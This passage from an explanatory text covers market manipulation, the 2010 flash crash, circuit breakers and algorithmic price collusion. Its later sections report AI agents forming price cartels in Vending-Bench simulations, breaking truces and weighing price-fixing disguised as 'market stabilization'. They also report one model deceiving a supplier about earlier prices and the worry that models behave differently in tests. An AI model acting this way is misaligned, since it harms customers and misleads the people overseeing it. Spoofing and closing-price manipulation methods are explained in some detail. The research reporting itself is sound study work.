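One defence is to replace the last price of the day with an average over a longer period. Suppose a contract on 10,000 shares settles at the average price of the 20,000 shares traded in the last half hour. The trader in the earlier example buys 500 of these shares and overpays by $125 in total. If the purchase doesn't affect other people's trades, it raises the average by $125 divided by 20,000, or $0.00625. The contract then pays only $62.50 more, so the trader loses money.

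With this kind of average, manipulation is profitable only if the contract covers more shares than people trade during the averaging period (20,000 shares in this example). But as Zhang observes, contracts are often larger than the trading volume behind a reference price.

The protection is also much weaker if price impact lasts. If the trader buys the 500 shares at the start of the half hour and the price stays $0.50 higher, the average rises by about $0.49. The contract then pays about $4,940 more, almost as much as if the last trade set the closing price.

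Indian exchanges already used a half-hour average to set closing prices during the period covered by the Jane Street case. SEBI calls the firm's alleged late-day trading "extended marking the close" because it lasted much longer than a burst of trades just before the close. Averaging may have made such a scheme more expensive, but a trader with a large enough options position could still afford it.

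In currency markets, banks paid billions of dollars in fines after their traders manipulated a benchmark based on one minute of trading. The benchmark's administrator widened the period to five minutes in 2015. But an average over a longer period responds more slowly to real news. If a token's price drops from $100 to $50 and stays there, a one-hour average is still about $92 ten minutes later. A lender that relies on the average would accept the token as collateral at nearly twice its market price.

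Closing auctions bring many buyers and sellers together at one moment, so a manipulator has to outweigh more orders than in ordinary trading. Athena avoided this by pushing the price just before the auction, because Nasdaq's rules kept the auction price close to the last ordinary trades. Exchanges publish imbalances between buy and sell orders to attract traders who can supply the missing orders, but Athena used them to see which stocks had buyers or sellers waiting. An auction that ignored the preceding price would be harder to influence in this way, but its price could jump if few people took part.

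Limits on positions reduce the incentive to move the price. Since October 2025, SEBI has capped a trader's intraday net position in index options at the equivalent of 50 billion rupees. Jane Street's alleged position on January 17, 2024, was more than nine times that. A lender can refuse to lend more against an asset than it could raise by selling the asset. These limits work only if the exchange or lender can see the trader's whole position, and the trader may hold part of it elsewhere or under another name.

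Other traders may not help stop the manipulation. In Shearer and colleagues' simulation, the traders who dealt with the manipulator made money from it, so they had no reason to avoid or report it. The losses fell on people who held contracts outside the market, where they might never see the trades that cost them money.

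## Flash crashes and programs that react to prices

A flash crash is a sudden, deep fall in prices that reverses within minutes. Trading programs can cause one even when nobody wants the price to move, and their owners may lose money. No news explained the best-known flash crash, on May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

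### Selling 9% of the volume

Staff at two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the day in a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* quotes at length. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect shares the company already held against a fall. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual.

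The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it sold. In an ordinary market this is a sensible way to avoid moving the price, because high volume usually means many people are ready to trade. The company had made a sale of this size once in the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that day, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

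| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program started selling. |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | They sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts remained on the buying side of the order book, under 1% of the level that morning. The exchange halted trading. |
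| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then rose. |
| 2:51 | The program finished selling. |
| 3:08 | The price was almost back to its level before the fall. |

The selling spread to shares because some traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many small investors had also placed orders to sell automatically if a price fell below a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

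### How sales raised the volume

The staff report compared the trading among high-frequency traders to a game of hot potato. Their programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. Each sale added to trading volume even though the contracts had not reached anyone who wanted to keep them. The selling program therefore responded to volume that its own sales had helped to create.

A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose unrelated trading amounts to $U$ contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells $S_t$ contracts in one minute, it will sell

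$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(U + m S_t)$$

in the next. As long as $0.09m$ is below 1, its sales settle at $0.09U/(1-0.09m)$ a minute. The table assumes that $U$ is 10,000.

| Times each contract changes hands | Contracts sold a minute, once settled | Minutes to sell 75,000, from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 76 |
| 5 | 1,636 | 47 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 16 |

If each contract changed hands 12 times, every 100 contracts the program sold would create 1,200 contracts of volume. The program would sell another 108 in response, so its selling rate would keep rising. A falling price often means that buyers are running out, but the rule did not depend on price, so the program did not slow down as the price fell. A minimum price or a fixed limit on sales per minute would have broken the loop.

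On the day of the crash, frightened traders also added volume unrelated to the program. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle concludes that the burst of volume sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary price impact.

### The other programs

This could happen while the high-frequency traders traded as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every account that traded the E-mini on May 6 and the three days before to compare second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in the price. High-frequency traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, and this pattern did not change during the crash. Slower market makers usually did the opposite, but their pattern did change during the crash.

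Neither group could have absorbed the sale, because their combined holdings never went above 6,000 contracts in the four days and the program had 75,000 to sell. Kyle concludes that high-frequency traders held too little to have caused or prevented the crash, although their selling made part of the fall worse.

Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program pushed the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the data company Nanex, which argues that the program never sent orders designed to trade immediately. They also cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that about half of its orders were market orders. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the halt began, and it sold the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly while the price was rising. Its sales therefore can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

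### Navinder Sarao

Five years later, US authorities alleged that a second program, used by Navinder Singh Sarao, had contributed to the crash. Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. He had asked a software company to adapt its trading program so that it could place several orders at different prices and cancel them if the market price came close to them.

Sarao used the program for layering, a form of spoofing that places false orders at several prices. It typically placed four to six very large sell orders one price step apart, with the nearest at least three steps above the best selling price. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. Sarao's false orders could stay on the book for hours, whereas Michael Coscia's programs showed theirs near the best price for a fraction of a second.

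On May 6, according to the US complaints, Sarao's layered orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. The program changed them more than 19,000 times before he cancelled them at about 2:40 p.m. He made about $879,000 that day.

British police arrested Sarao in April 2015 at the request of the United States, which charged him with 22 counts of wire fraud, commodities fraud, manipulation and spoofing. Schaeffer's Research's *Who Else is to Blame for the Flash Crash?* (2015) quotes the Justice Department's estimate that he earned $40 million from his trading between 2010 and 2014. After his extradition, he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to give up $12.9 million in illegal profits. A settlement with the CFTC added a penalty of $25.7 million and a permanent trading ban.

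In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison, followed by a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had not asked for more prison time, citing his extensive cooperation and his autism.

His guilty plea did not settle whether he had helped to cause the crash, because neither count required proof of that. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC as saying in its complaint that his activity "directly contributed" to the fall. The CFTC argued that the false orders made the order book look heavily tilted towards sellers, which discouraged other traders from buying. Simulations and measurements of real order books both suggest that large waiting orders can have this effect.

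Aldrich and colleagues disagree. They simulated a market using the staff report's explanation that markets become unstable when few orders are waiting. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* quotes their conclusion that it is "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, or that the crash was a foreseeable result of them.

The timing and the amounts support Aldrich and colleagues' account. Sarao withdrew his layered orders before the steepest part of the fall, about five minutes before the price reached its lowest point. By then his false orders had been worth at most about a tenth of the $1.9 billion of futures that the fund company's program sold before the halt. He also kept spoofing for years without another crash like it.

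But these points mainly count against the claim that Sarao's orders were enough to cause the crash. The CFTC claimed only that they contributed to it. If some buyers had withdrawn earlier in the afternoon because of his orders, they would not necessarily have returned when he cancelled those orders. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without him, so a small contribution is hard to prove or rule out.

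### Citigroup's mistaken order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order for $444 billion.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares in pieces over the rest of the day. A pop-up window had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling and could dismiss them all without reading them. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Prices dropped across Europe, and Sweden's main share index briefly fell about 8%.

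Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In May 2024 two regulators fined its London trading business for weak controls, not for manipulation. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it £33.9 million.

### Error, feedback and manipulation

The programs in these events went wrong in different ways, although people often describe all of the events as algorithms crashing the market. Citigroup's program carried out a mistaken instruction. Waddell & Reed's program carried out the instruction its owner intended, but its sales increased the volume that determined how much it sold next. Sarao's program misled other traders so that he could profit from their reactions.

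These cases can be distinguished by who gained from the change in price. The drop cost Citigroup money, and the fund company received less for the contracts it sold as prices fell. Both would have preferred to sell without moving the price. Sarao's false orders helped him only if they affected other traders.

Training a program on profit can teach it not to sell too fast, provided the training includes markets where doing so loses money. The same training could strengthen manipulation, since manipulation increases the reward. It also doesn't reliably prevent feedback between programs with different owners, because each program is penalized only for its own losses and may do best in a falling market by selling before the others.

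### Could a program learn to profit from instability?

A program that profits from large price movements could learn to make them larger. Hall raised this possibility in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system. He imagined two trading programs based on neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do.

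Hall's main concern about Val was that many similar programs would make the same trades and fail at the same time. He worried that Flo could learn that turbulent markets are profitable. If so, he asked, "why would it not act to increase the likelihood or size" of such opportunities? He added that this incentive might become apparent only when a shock hit the market.

Suppose a program holds options that pay $10,000 for every 1% the index moves in either direction, and it can sell some shares at a trading cost of $3,000. On a quiet day, the sale would move the index by 0.1% and add $1,000 to the payment, so the program does better by not selling. On a day when bad news has driven buyers away and other programs sell whenever the price falls, the same sale pushes the index down by a further 0.5%, which adds $5,000 to the payment and leaves a profit of $2,000. Someone who tested the program only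 on quiet days would not see it sell shares to move the index.

The program could learn to make markets unstable without valuing instability for its own sake. Q-learning values an action partly by the situation it leads to, so if turbulent markets have been profitable, actions that make turbulence more likely will get higher value estimates. But the program is unlikely to learn this from recorded data, which contains few crashes and doesn't react to the program's trades.

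The Bank of England repeated the concern in its April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, suggesting that models might learn that stress events are profitable and act to make them more likely. The report also warned of correlated behavior, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*. That October, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

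A year later, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same month, says recent incidents show the difficulty of "aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics".

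None of these warnings is based on a case of a program learning to destabilize a market. Hall called his speech an extended thought experiment and said he was describing future risks, not anything he saw in the market. He cited a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, which found that trading firms used machine learning widely but relied mostly on simple statistical models rather than neural networks.

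Experiments support some steps of the argument. Mizuta's pump-and-dump program learned to trigger buying by trend followers and profit from it, which is close to what Hall fears from Flo. But Mizuta's traders were unusually easy to influence, and the program exploited a price rise it had started rather than waiting for an outside shock and making it worse.

Researchers could test this directly by training a program for profit in a market that reacts to its trades and sometimes suffers a shock. They could then repeat the training with the same shocks but in a market where the program's trades had no effect on prices. If the program sold more heavily after a shock only in the first market, that would be good evidence that it had learned to amplify shocks because doing so was profitable.

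The evidence is stronger that programs are dangerous when they react in the same way. The 2010 crash shows that programs can drive a price down together while each follows its usual rules. Programs built on the same AI models may react even more alike. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this concern about traders who rely on a few models with overlapping training data.

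The Bank of England is studying the problem with the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes their Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's testing will focus on herding, in which traders copy one another or react alike. Agents could herd without having learned that instability is profitable, so herding alone would not confirm Hall's concern about Flo.

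How soon this matters depends on how much freedom firms give their programs. Business Quarter reports that in an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 22% of the financial firms that answered in full had introduced AI agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee thinks firms have so far made limited use of such agents in the most important financial functions.

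### What circuit breakers do

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading or blocks trades at extreme prices. The one that halted E-mini trading in 2010 is designed to stop a chain reaction of automatic sell orders, in which each sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. It activates when a chain reaction would move the price more than six index points (about half a percent at the time) in either direction. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction that set a single starting price.

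A pause in trading can interrupt feedback by stopping the chain of automatic orders, halting the growth in volume that a program like Waddell & Reed's uses to set its pace, and giving buyers time to return. The E-mini price steadied as soon as trading resumed, which suggests that the pause helped. But this is only one event, and the price might have recovered anyway.

The pause did not cover shares, many of which kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The breaker for the whole stock market required the Dow to fall 10%, and it fell a little over 9%. US regulators have since introduced two further protections:

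- For each share, exchanges reject trades outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.
- If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings a second pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

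The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic.

Halts can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some of the funds held shares that had stopped trading, so market makers could not tell what the funds were worth and were reluctant to buy them. Traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. A program trained in a simulator that includes halts could learn to do the same.

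Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (July 2026) reported that the Bank was considering further safeguards. A kill switch can turn off one program and leave the rest of the market running, but someone has to identify the right program first. That would have been difficult in 2010, when regulators took almost five months to explain the crash and about another four and a half years to accuse Sarao.

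Circuit breakers do little against manipulation that moves prices only slightly. Coscia's profit of two cents a barrel came from a movement far too small to trigger a halt. Circuit breakers also don't remove a program's incentives. A halt may limit what a program that profits from falling prices can gain by making a crash worse, but the program can still profit from the fall before the halt.

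## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Programs that react to one another can keep a price high as well as drive it down. A trading program can only influence a market price, but a shop or an airline sets its own prices, and many sellers now use software to do this. A seller that wants to maximize profit can usually gain by slightly undercutting its rivals. If every seller does this, prices fall and they all earn less. Sellers can avoid this by agreeing to keep prices high, which is illegal in most countries, or by each learning that rivals will retaliate against a price cut.

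Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing or trading programs reach profits above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. Each seller discussed below has its own program, unlike the landlords accused of sharing RealPage's rent-setting software.

### Two sellers with fifteen prices each

The best-known experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learning programs each sold one of two similar products. In every period both chose a price at the same moment, and seller $i$ then sold to a share of customers

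$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1} .$$

Each unit cost 1 to supply, so the seller's profit was $(p_i-1)\,q_i$. The 2 stands for the quality of the products, and the last 1 in the denominator for customers who buy nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to customers, and a smaller number would make customers switch more readily to the cheaper one. The formula gives these profits:

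| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

At the competitive price, 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both products would charge the monopoly price, 1.92. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, either can earn about 0.07 more by undercutting the other for one period. But if the other seller responded by charging 1.47 from then on, the one that undercut would earn about 0.11 less in every later period. This threat deters a seller that values the next period's profit at more than about 40% of this period's, and the programs valued it at 95%.

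A program can punish a price cut only if it has a record of it. Each program's state was the pair of prices from the previous period. Each program could choose from 15 prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92, so there were 225 states and 3,375 entries in its table of estimates. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude.

At first the programs chose prices at random. The probability of a random choice in period $t$ was $e^{-\beta t}$, and in the main version of the experiment $\beta$ was 0.000004. A program therefore chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% after a million. A run ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

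Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the index

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi_N$ the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ the monopoly profit. The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. It averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs of the main version, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.320. When they tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

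The programs reached these profits with different pricing patterns. In 28% of runs, both ended up charging the same constant price. In another 37%, their prices were constant but different, and in the rest their prices followed a repeating cycle.

### What a forced price cut reveals

High prices can also come from programs that have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs kept output low and prices high even without memory, which left them unable to punish rivals. Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by a system of reward and punishment.

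To look for such a system, Calvano and colleagues let the programs finish learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. After that, it set its own prices again. The other program followed its learned strategy throughout.

In runs where both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program responded to a forced cut, large or small, by lowering its own price to about 1.54. In most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. Under the demand formula, the best one-period cut from 1.78 raises a seller's profit from 0.323 to about 0.356. In the next period, with both prices near 1.54, it earns about 0.250, so it loses more than twice what it gained. Over all later periods, forced cuts reduced the discounted profit of the program that cut its price by 3% to 4% on average, and the most tempting cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

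After one program was forced to make a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Prices that were drifting back to their usual level would not have fallen further first. The program that had been forced to cut lowered its price further as soon as it regained control, even though the other program's last price was still high, so its estimates must already have reflected the coming retaliation.

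Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that collusion depends on. When the programs gave the next period's profit only 35% of the weight of the current period's, the index fell to 0.16, and the gaps between the 15 available prices could account for most of what remained. Programs without memory also ended up near the competitive level. These comparisons are good evidence that the programs in the main version had learned to deter price cuts rather than just failed to discover them.

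In about half of the runs, at least one program could have earned more against the other's final strategy, although the average loss was only 0.2%.

The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Random changes in demand reduced the index to between 0.70 and 0.80. Collusion weakened most when one seller kept entering and leaving the market at random. In that case, the index fell below 0.60, punishments became mild, and many price cuts were profitable.

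### How much depends on the learning method

The most practical objection is that the programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed an average of 850,000 periods, which is eight years at one price change every five minutes and 97 years at one an hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before the programs had finished learning, and that in financial markets millions of periods could pass within days or even hours.

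Firms could also train their programs in advance. Calvano and colleagues tested this by giving trained programs new partners. The index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. It then recovered to slightly below its earlier level, in less than a tenth of the original time. In contrast, the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a result in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

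*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced learning programs in the same simulated market. In some runs they learned collusive prices much sooner, and each program's strategy was the best response to the other's. An earlier review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes a version of Q-learning with neural networks that also colluded sooner, though at lower profits. Against an ordinary Q-learning program, this version exploited its slower rival instead of colluding. Results from two identical programs may therefore not apply to markets where each firm chooses its own software.

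Another objection is that collusion depends on how the programs explore. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude at all. A program can't learn to collude with a rival that sets prices at random, since such a rival doesn't punish price cuts. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, exploration faded, so each program faced a more predictable rival. Real firms would also want exploration to fade, because random prices cost them money, but nobody knows how quickly they would reduce it.

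In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin argue that too little exploration can produce what looks like collusion. They studied programs that learned to buy and sell electricity with batteries. The same thing could happen with programs that set prices for two competing shops. One program might try a low price while its rival's price is also low, record a poor profit, and never try that price again, even after the rival raises its price. Both programs then charge high prices because neither has learned that undercutting the other would increase its profit.

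This kind of high price is fragile because a better program would learn to undercut it. If a program punishes price cuts, however, even a clever rival has a reason to keep its price high. The two cases look the same to customers until a seller cuts its price.

In the main version of the experiment, the forced price cuts are a good answer to Abada and Lambin's argument, but this isn't true for every way of exploring. In one variation, Calvano and colleagues turned off random exploration and gave every entry in the table a high starting value, so the programs kept trying new prices as each one earned less than its starting value implied. These programs colluded almost perfectly, which could mean either that they had learned especially good punishments or that they had explored too little. *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues' reply to similar work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, distinguishes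 this mechanical exploration from random exploration and maintains that random exploration leads to genuinely collusive strategies.

In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the Q-learning program works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. They argue that Q-learning would not easily lead to collusion in practice. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* also reports that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The experiment by Calvano and colleagues is therefore best read as proof that, in a small and stable market, a simple program rewarded for profit can learn to punish price cuts without anyone suggesting it.

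### German petrol stations

Evidence from real sellers is harder to get because firms rarely reveal how they set prices. German petrol stations are a partial exception because they have to report every price change to a public authority. Software that learns to set fuel prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first circulated in 2020 and published in 2024.

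They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from the prices. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. If at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time, they counted the station as an adopter. They then compared margins, meaning the difference between the price of fuel and its cost to the station. The 2020 version gives these results:

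| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| Adopters without a local competitor | None found |
| Adopters with local competitors | +9% |
| Two competing stations, one adopted | None found |
| Two competing stations, both adopted | +28% |

Collusion between programs would produce this pattern. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, as should stations whose only competitor had not adopted the software. Where both stations adopted it, margins began to rise only after about a year, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn.

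But the software can't have learned the way the programs did in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that the German prices changed about once an hour on average. A year of hourly changes is fewer than 9,000 periods, about 1% of what the Q-learning programs needed. Either the real software learned much faster, its developers had trained it in advance, or margins rose for another reason.

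The study only partly supports a causal conclusion, because stations chose whether to adopt the software, and an owner who expected higher margins might have been more willing to pay for it. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption across each station's brand, which depends more on decisions at headquarters than on conditions at one station. This works if the brand's decision affected a station's margin only through the software. The results could mislead if headquarters made other changes at the same time, such as a new policy of avoiding price wars.

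The method of identifying adopters has a similar weakness. A station that started to change its prices more often for reasons unrelated to software would count as an adopter. If such mistakes were random, they would probably make the measured effect too small. But if two rival stations had both adopted a new pricing strategy without software, the measured effect could have included the higher margins that came from that strategy.

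Prices alone also can't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or followed rules that a developer wrote to match competitors quickly. Only the first would be learned behavior in a live market, the fourth and strongest grade of evidence.

### Sellers built on language models

A language model can set prices without first training in the market, and it has already learned a great deal about business from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether such models would also keep prices high. They used a simulated market like the one in the Q-learning experiment, with a separate model setting each firm's price.

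Each model's instructions were to maximize long-term profit. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, and did not include the demand formula or the fact that the competitor was a computer. After every period, each model received all the prices and the demand for its own product. The models could not send messages and could influence one another only through their prices. Pairs of models quickly and consistently reached prices and profits well above the competitive level.

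Fish and colleagues then compared two versions of the instructions that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit. The other mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly. Neither wording would look suspicious to a manager or a regulator, so a firm could raise its prices this way without intending to.

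The models wrote out their reasoning before setting a price, and those given the long-term-profit instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, and let it continue. Prices were substantially higher after this change, and lower when the inserted passage was about undercutting. Few experiments on collusion can test a motive this directly, but the result shows only that such reasoning can raise prices, not that it explains the instructions' whole effect.

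A statistical analysis of the prices also found a pattern of punishment. The models responded to a competitor's low price with low prices of their own over several periods, and the response gradually weakened. The pattern was stronger with the instructions that led to higher prices.

The high prices persisted when Fish and colleagues added random noise, made the firms unequal, or paired different kinds of pricing agents, and when they used GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those available when the project began. Two of the main doubts about Q-learning, its long training and its dependence on an identical rival, do not apply to these experiments. But the experiments do not show that the models discovered collusion for themselves, because their training data already included text about price wars. Fish and colleagues say it is an open question what in that training makes the models avoid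 price cuts.

Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Better predictions of what customers will pay could explain the faster increase without collusion.

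### Cartels between simulated vending machines

When language models can exchange messages, they can explicitly agree on prices. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which sellers run by language models could message one another. One seller, based on DeepSeek R1, proposed a minimum price of 70 dollars "to protect profits".

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has seen this repeatedly in longer simulations. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. It starts with $500 and chooses its own stock, suppliers and prices. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location, can email one another, and are told to make as much money as possible. The table gives results from four rounds in 2026. Anthropic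 makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Reported | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Opus 4.6 formed a cartel |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started them all, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games |
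| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

In the February round, the price of bottled water rose to three dollars, and Opus 4.6 wrote "My pricing coordination worked!", as Futurism reported.

Fable 5's written reasoning shows that it could identify price-fixing as wrong and still consider it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered offering a competitor a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

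The arena results for Fable 5 came from only five runs, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and it tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email.

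These agreements often didn't last. In the July round, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). Syzov's *Claude Opus 5 became "ruthless" running a vending machine* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same article, adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus 5. Management sent a standard reply to every report and never intervened.

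Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The task may have encouraged this, because Syzov describes the goal as earning more than the other models. Breaking a cartel helps a model do that, while staying in one that makes everyone equally rich doesn't. A firm that only wanted high profits would have more reason to keep its promises.

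The simulation may also affect how the models behave. Fable 5 sometimes justified misconduct by pointing out that the customers were simulated, so it might act differently in a real shop. But a model that recognizes a test might also behave better in it than elsewhere.

The September round shows that a profit goal and a way to communicate don't always lead to cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 may have faced less temptation than Opus 5, because it had different competitors and none of them colluded. But Opus 5 had proposed cartels as well as joining them, which suggests that the models themselves differ.

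Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a business alone, about $9,200 compared with $11,200. Refusing to join cartels can't explain that gap, because a model running alone has no competitors to collude with. Opus 5.5 also still used other dishonest ways of making money. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts.

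## Trading programs that learn to act together

Traders with private information face a choice much like that of competing sellers. If two funds both know that an asset is worth more than its price, each fund's purchases raise the price and leave less profit for the other. They would earn more together if both bought less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether Q-learning programs would learn this restraint in a simulated market. In a second study, they gave the programs the ability to plan ahead, and the programs learned to push prices too far instead.

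### Two informed traders and a market maker

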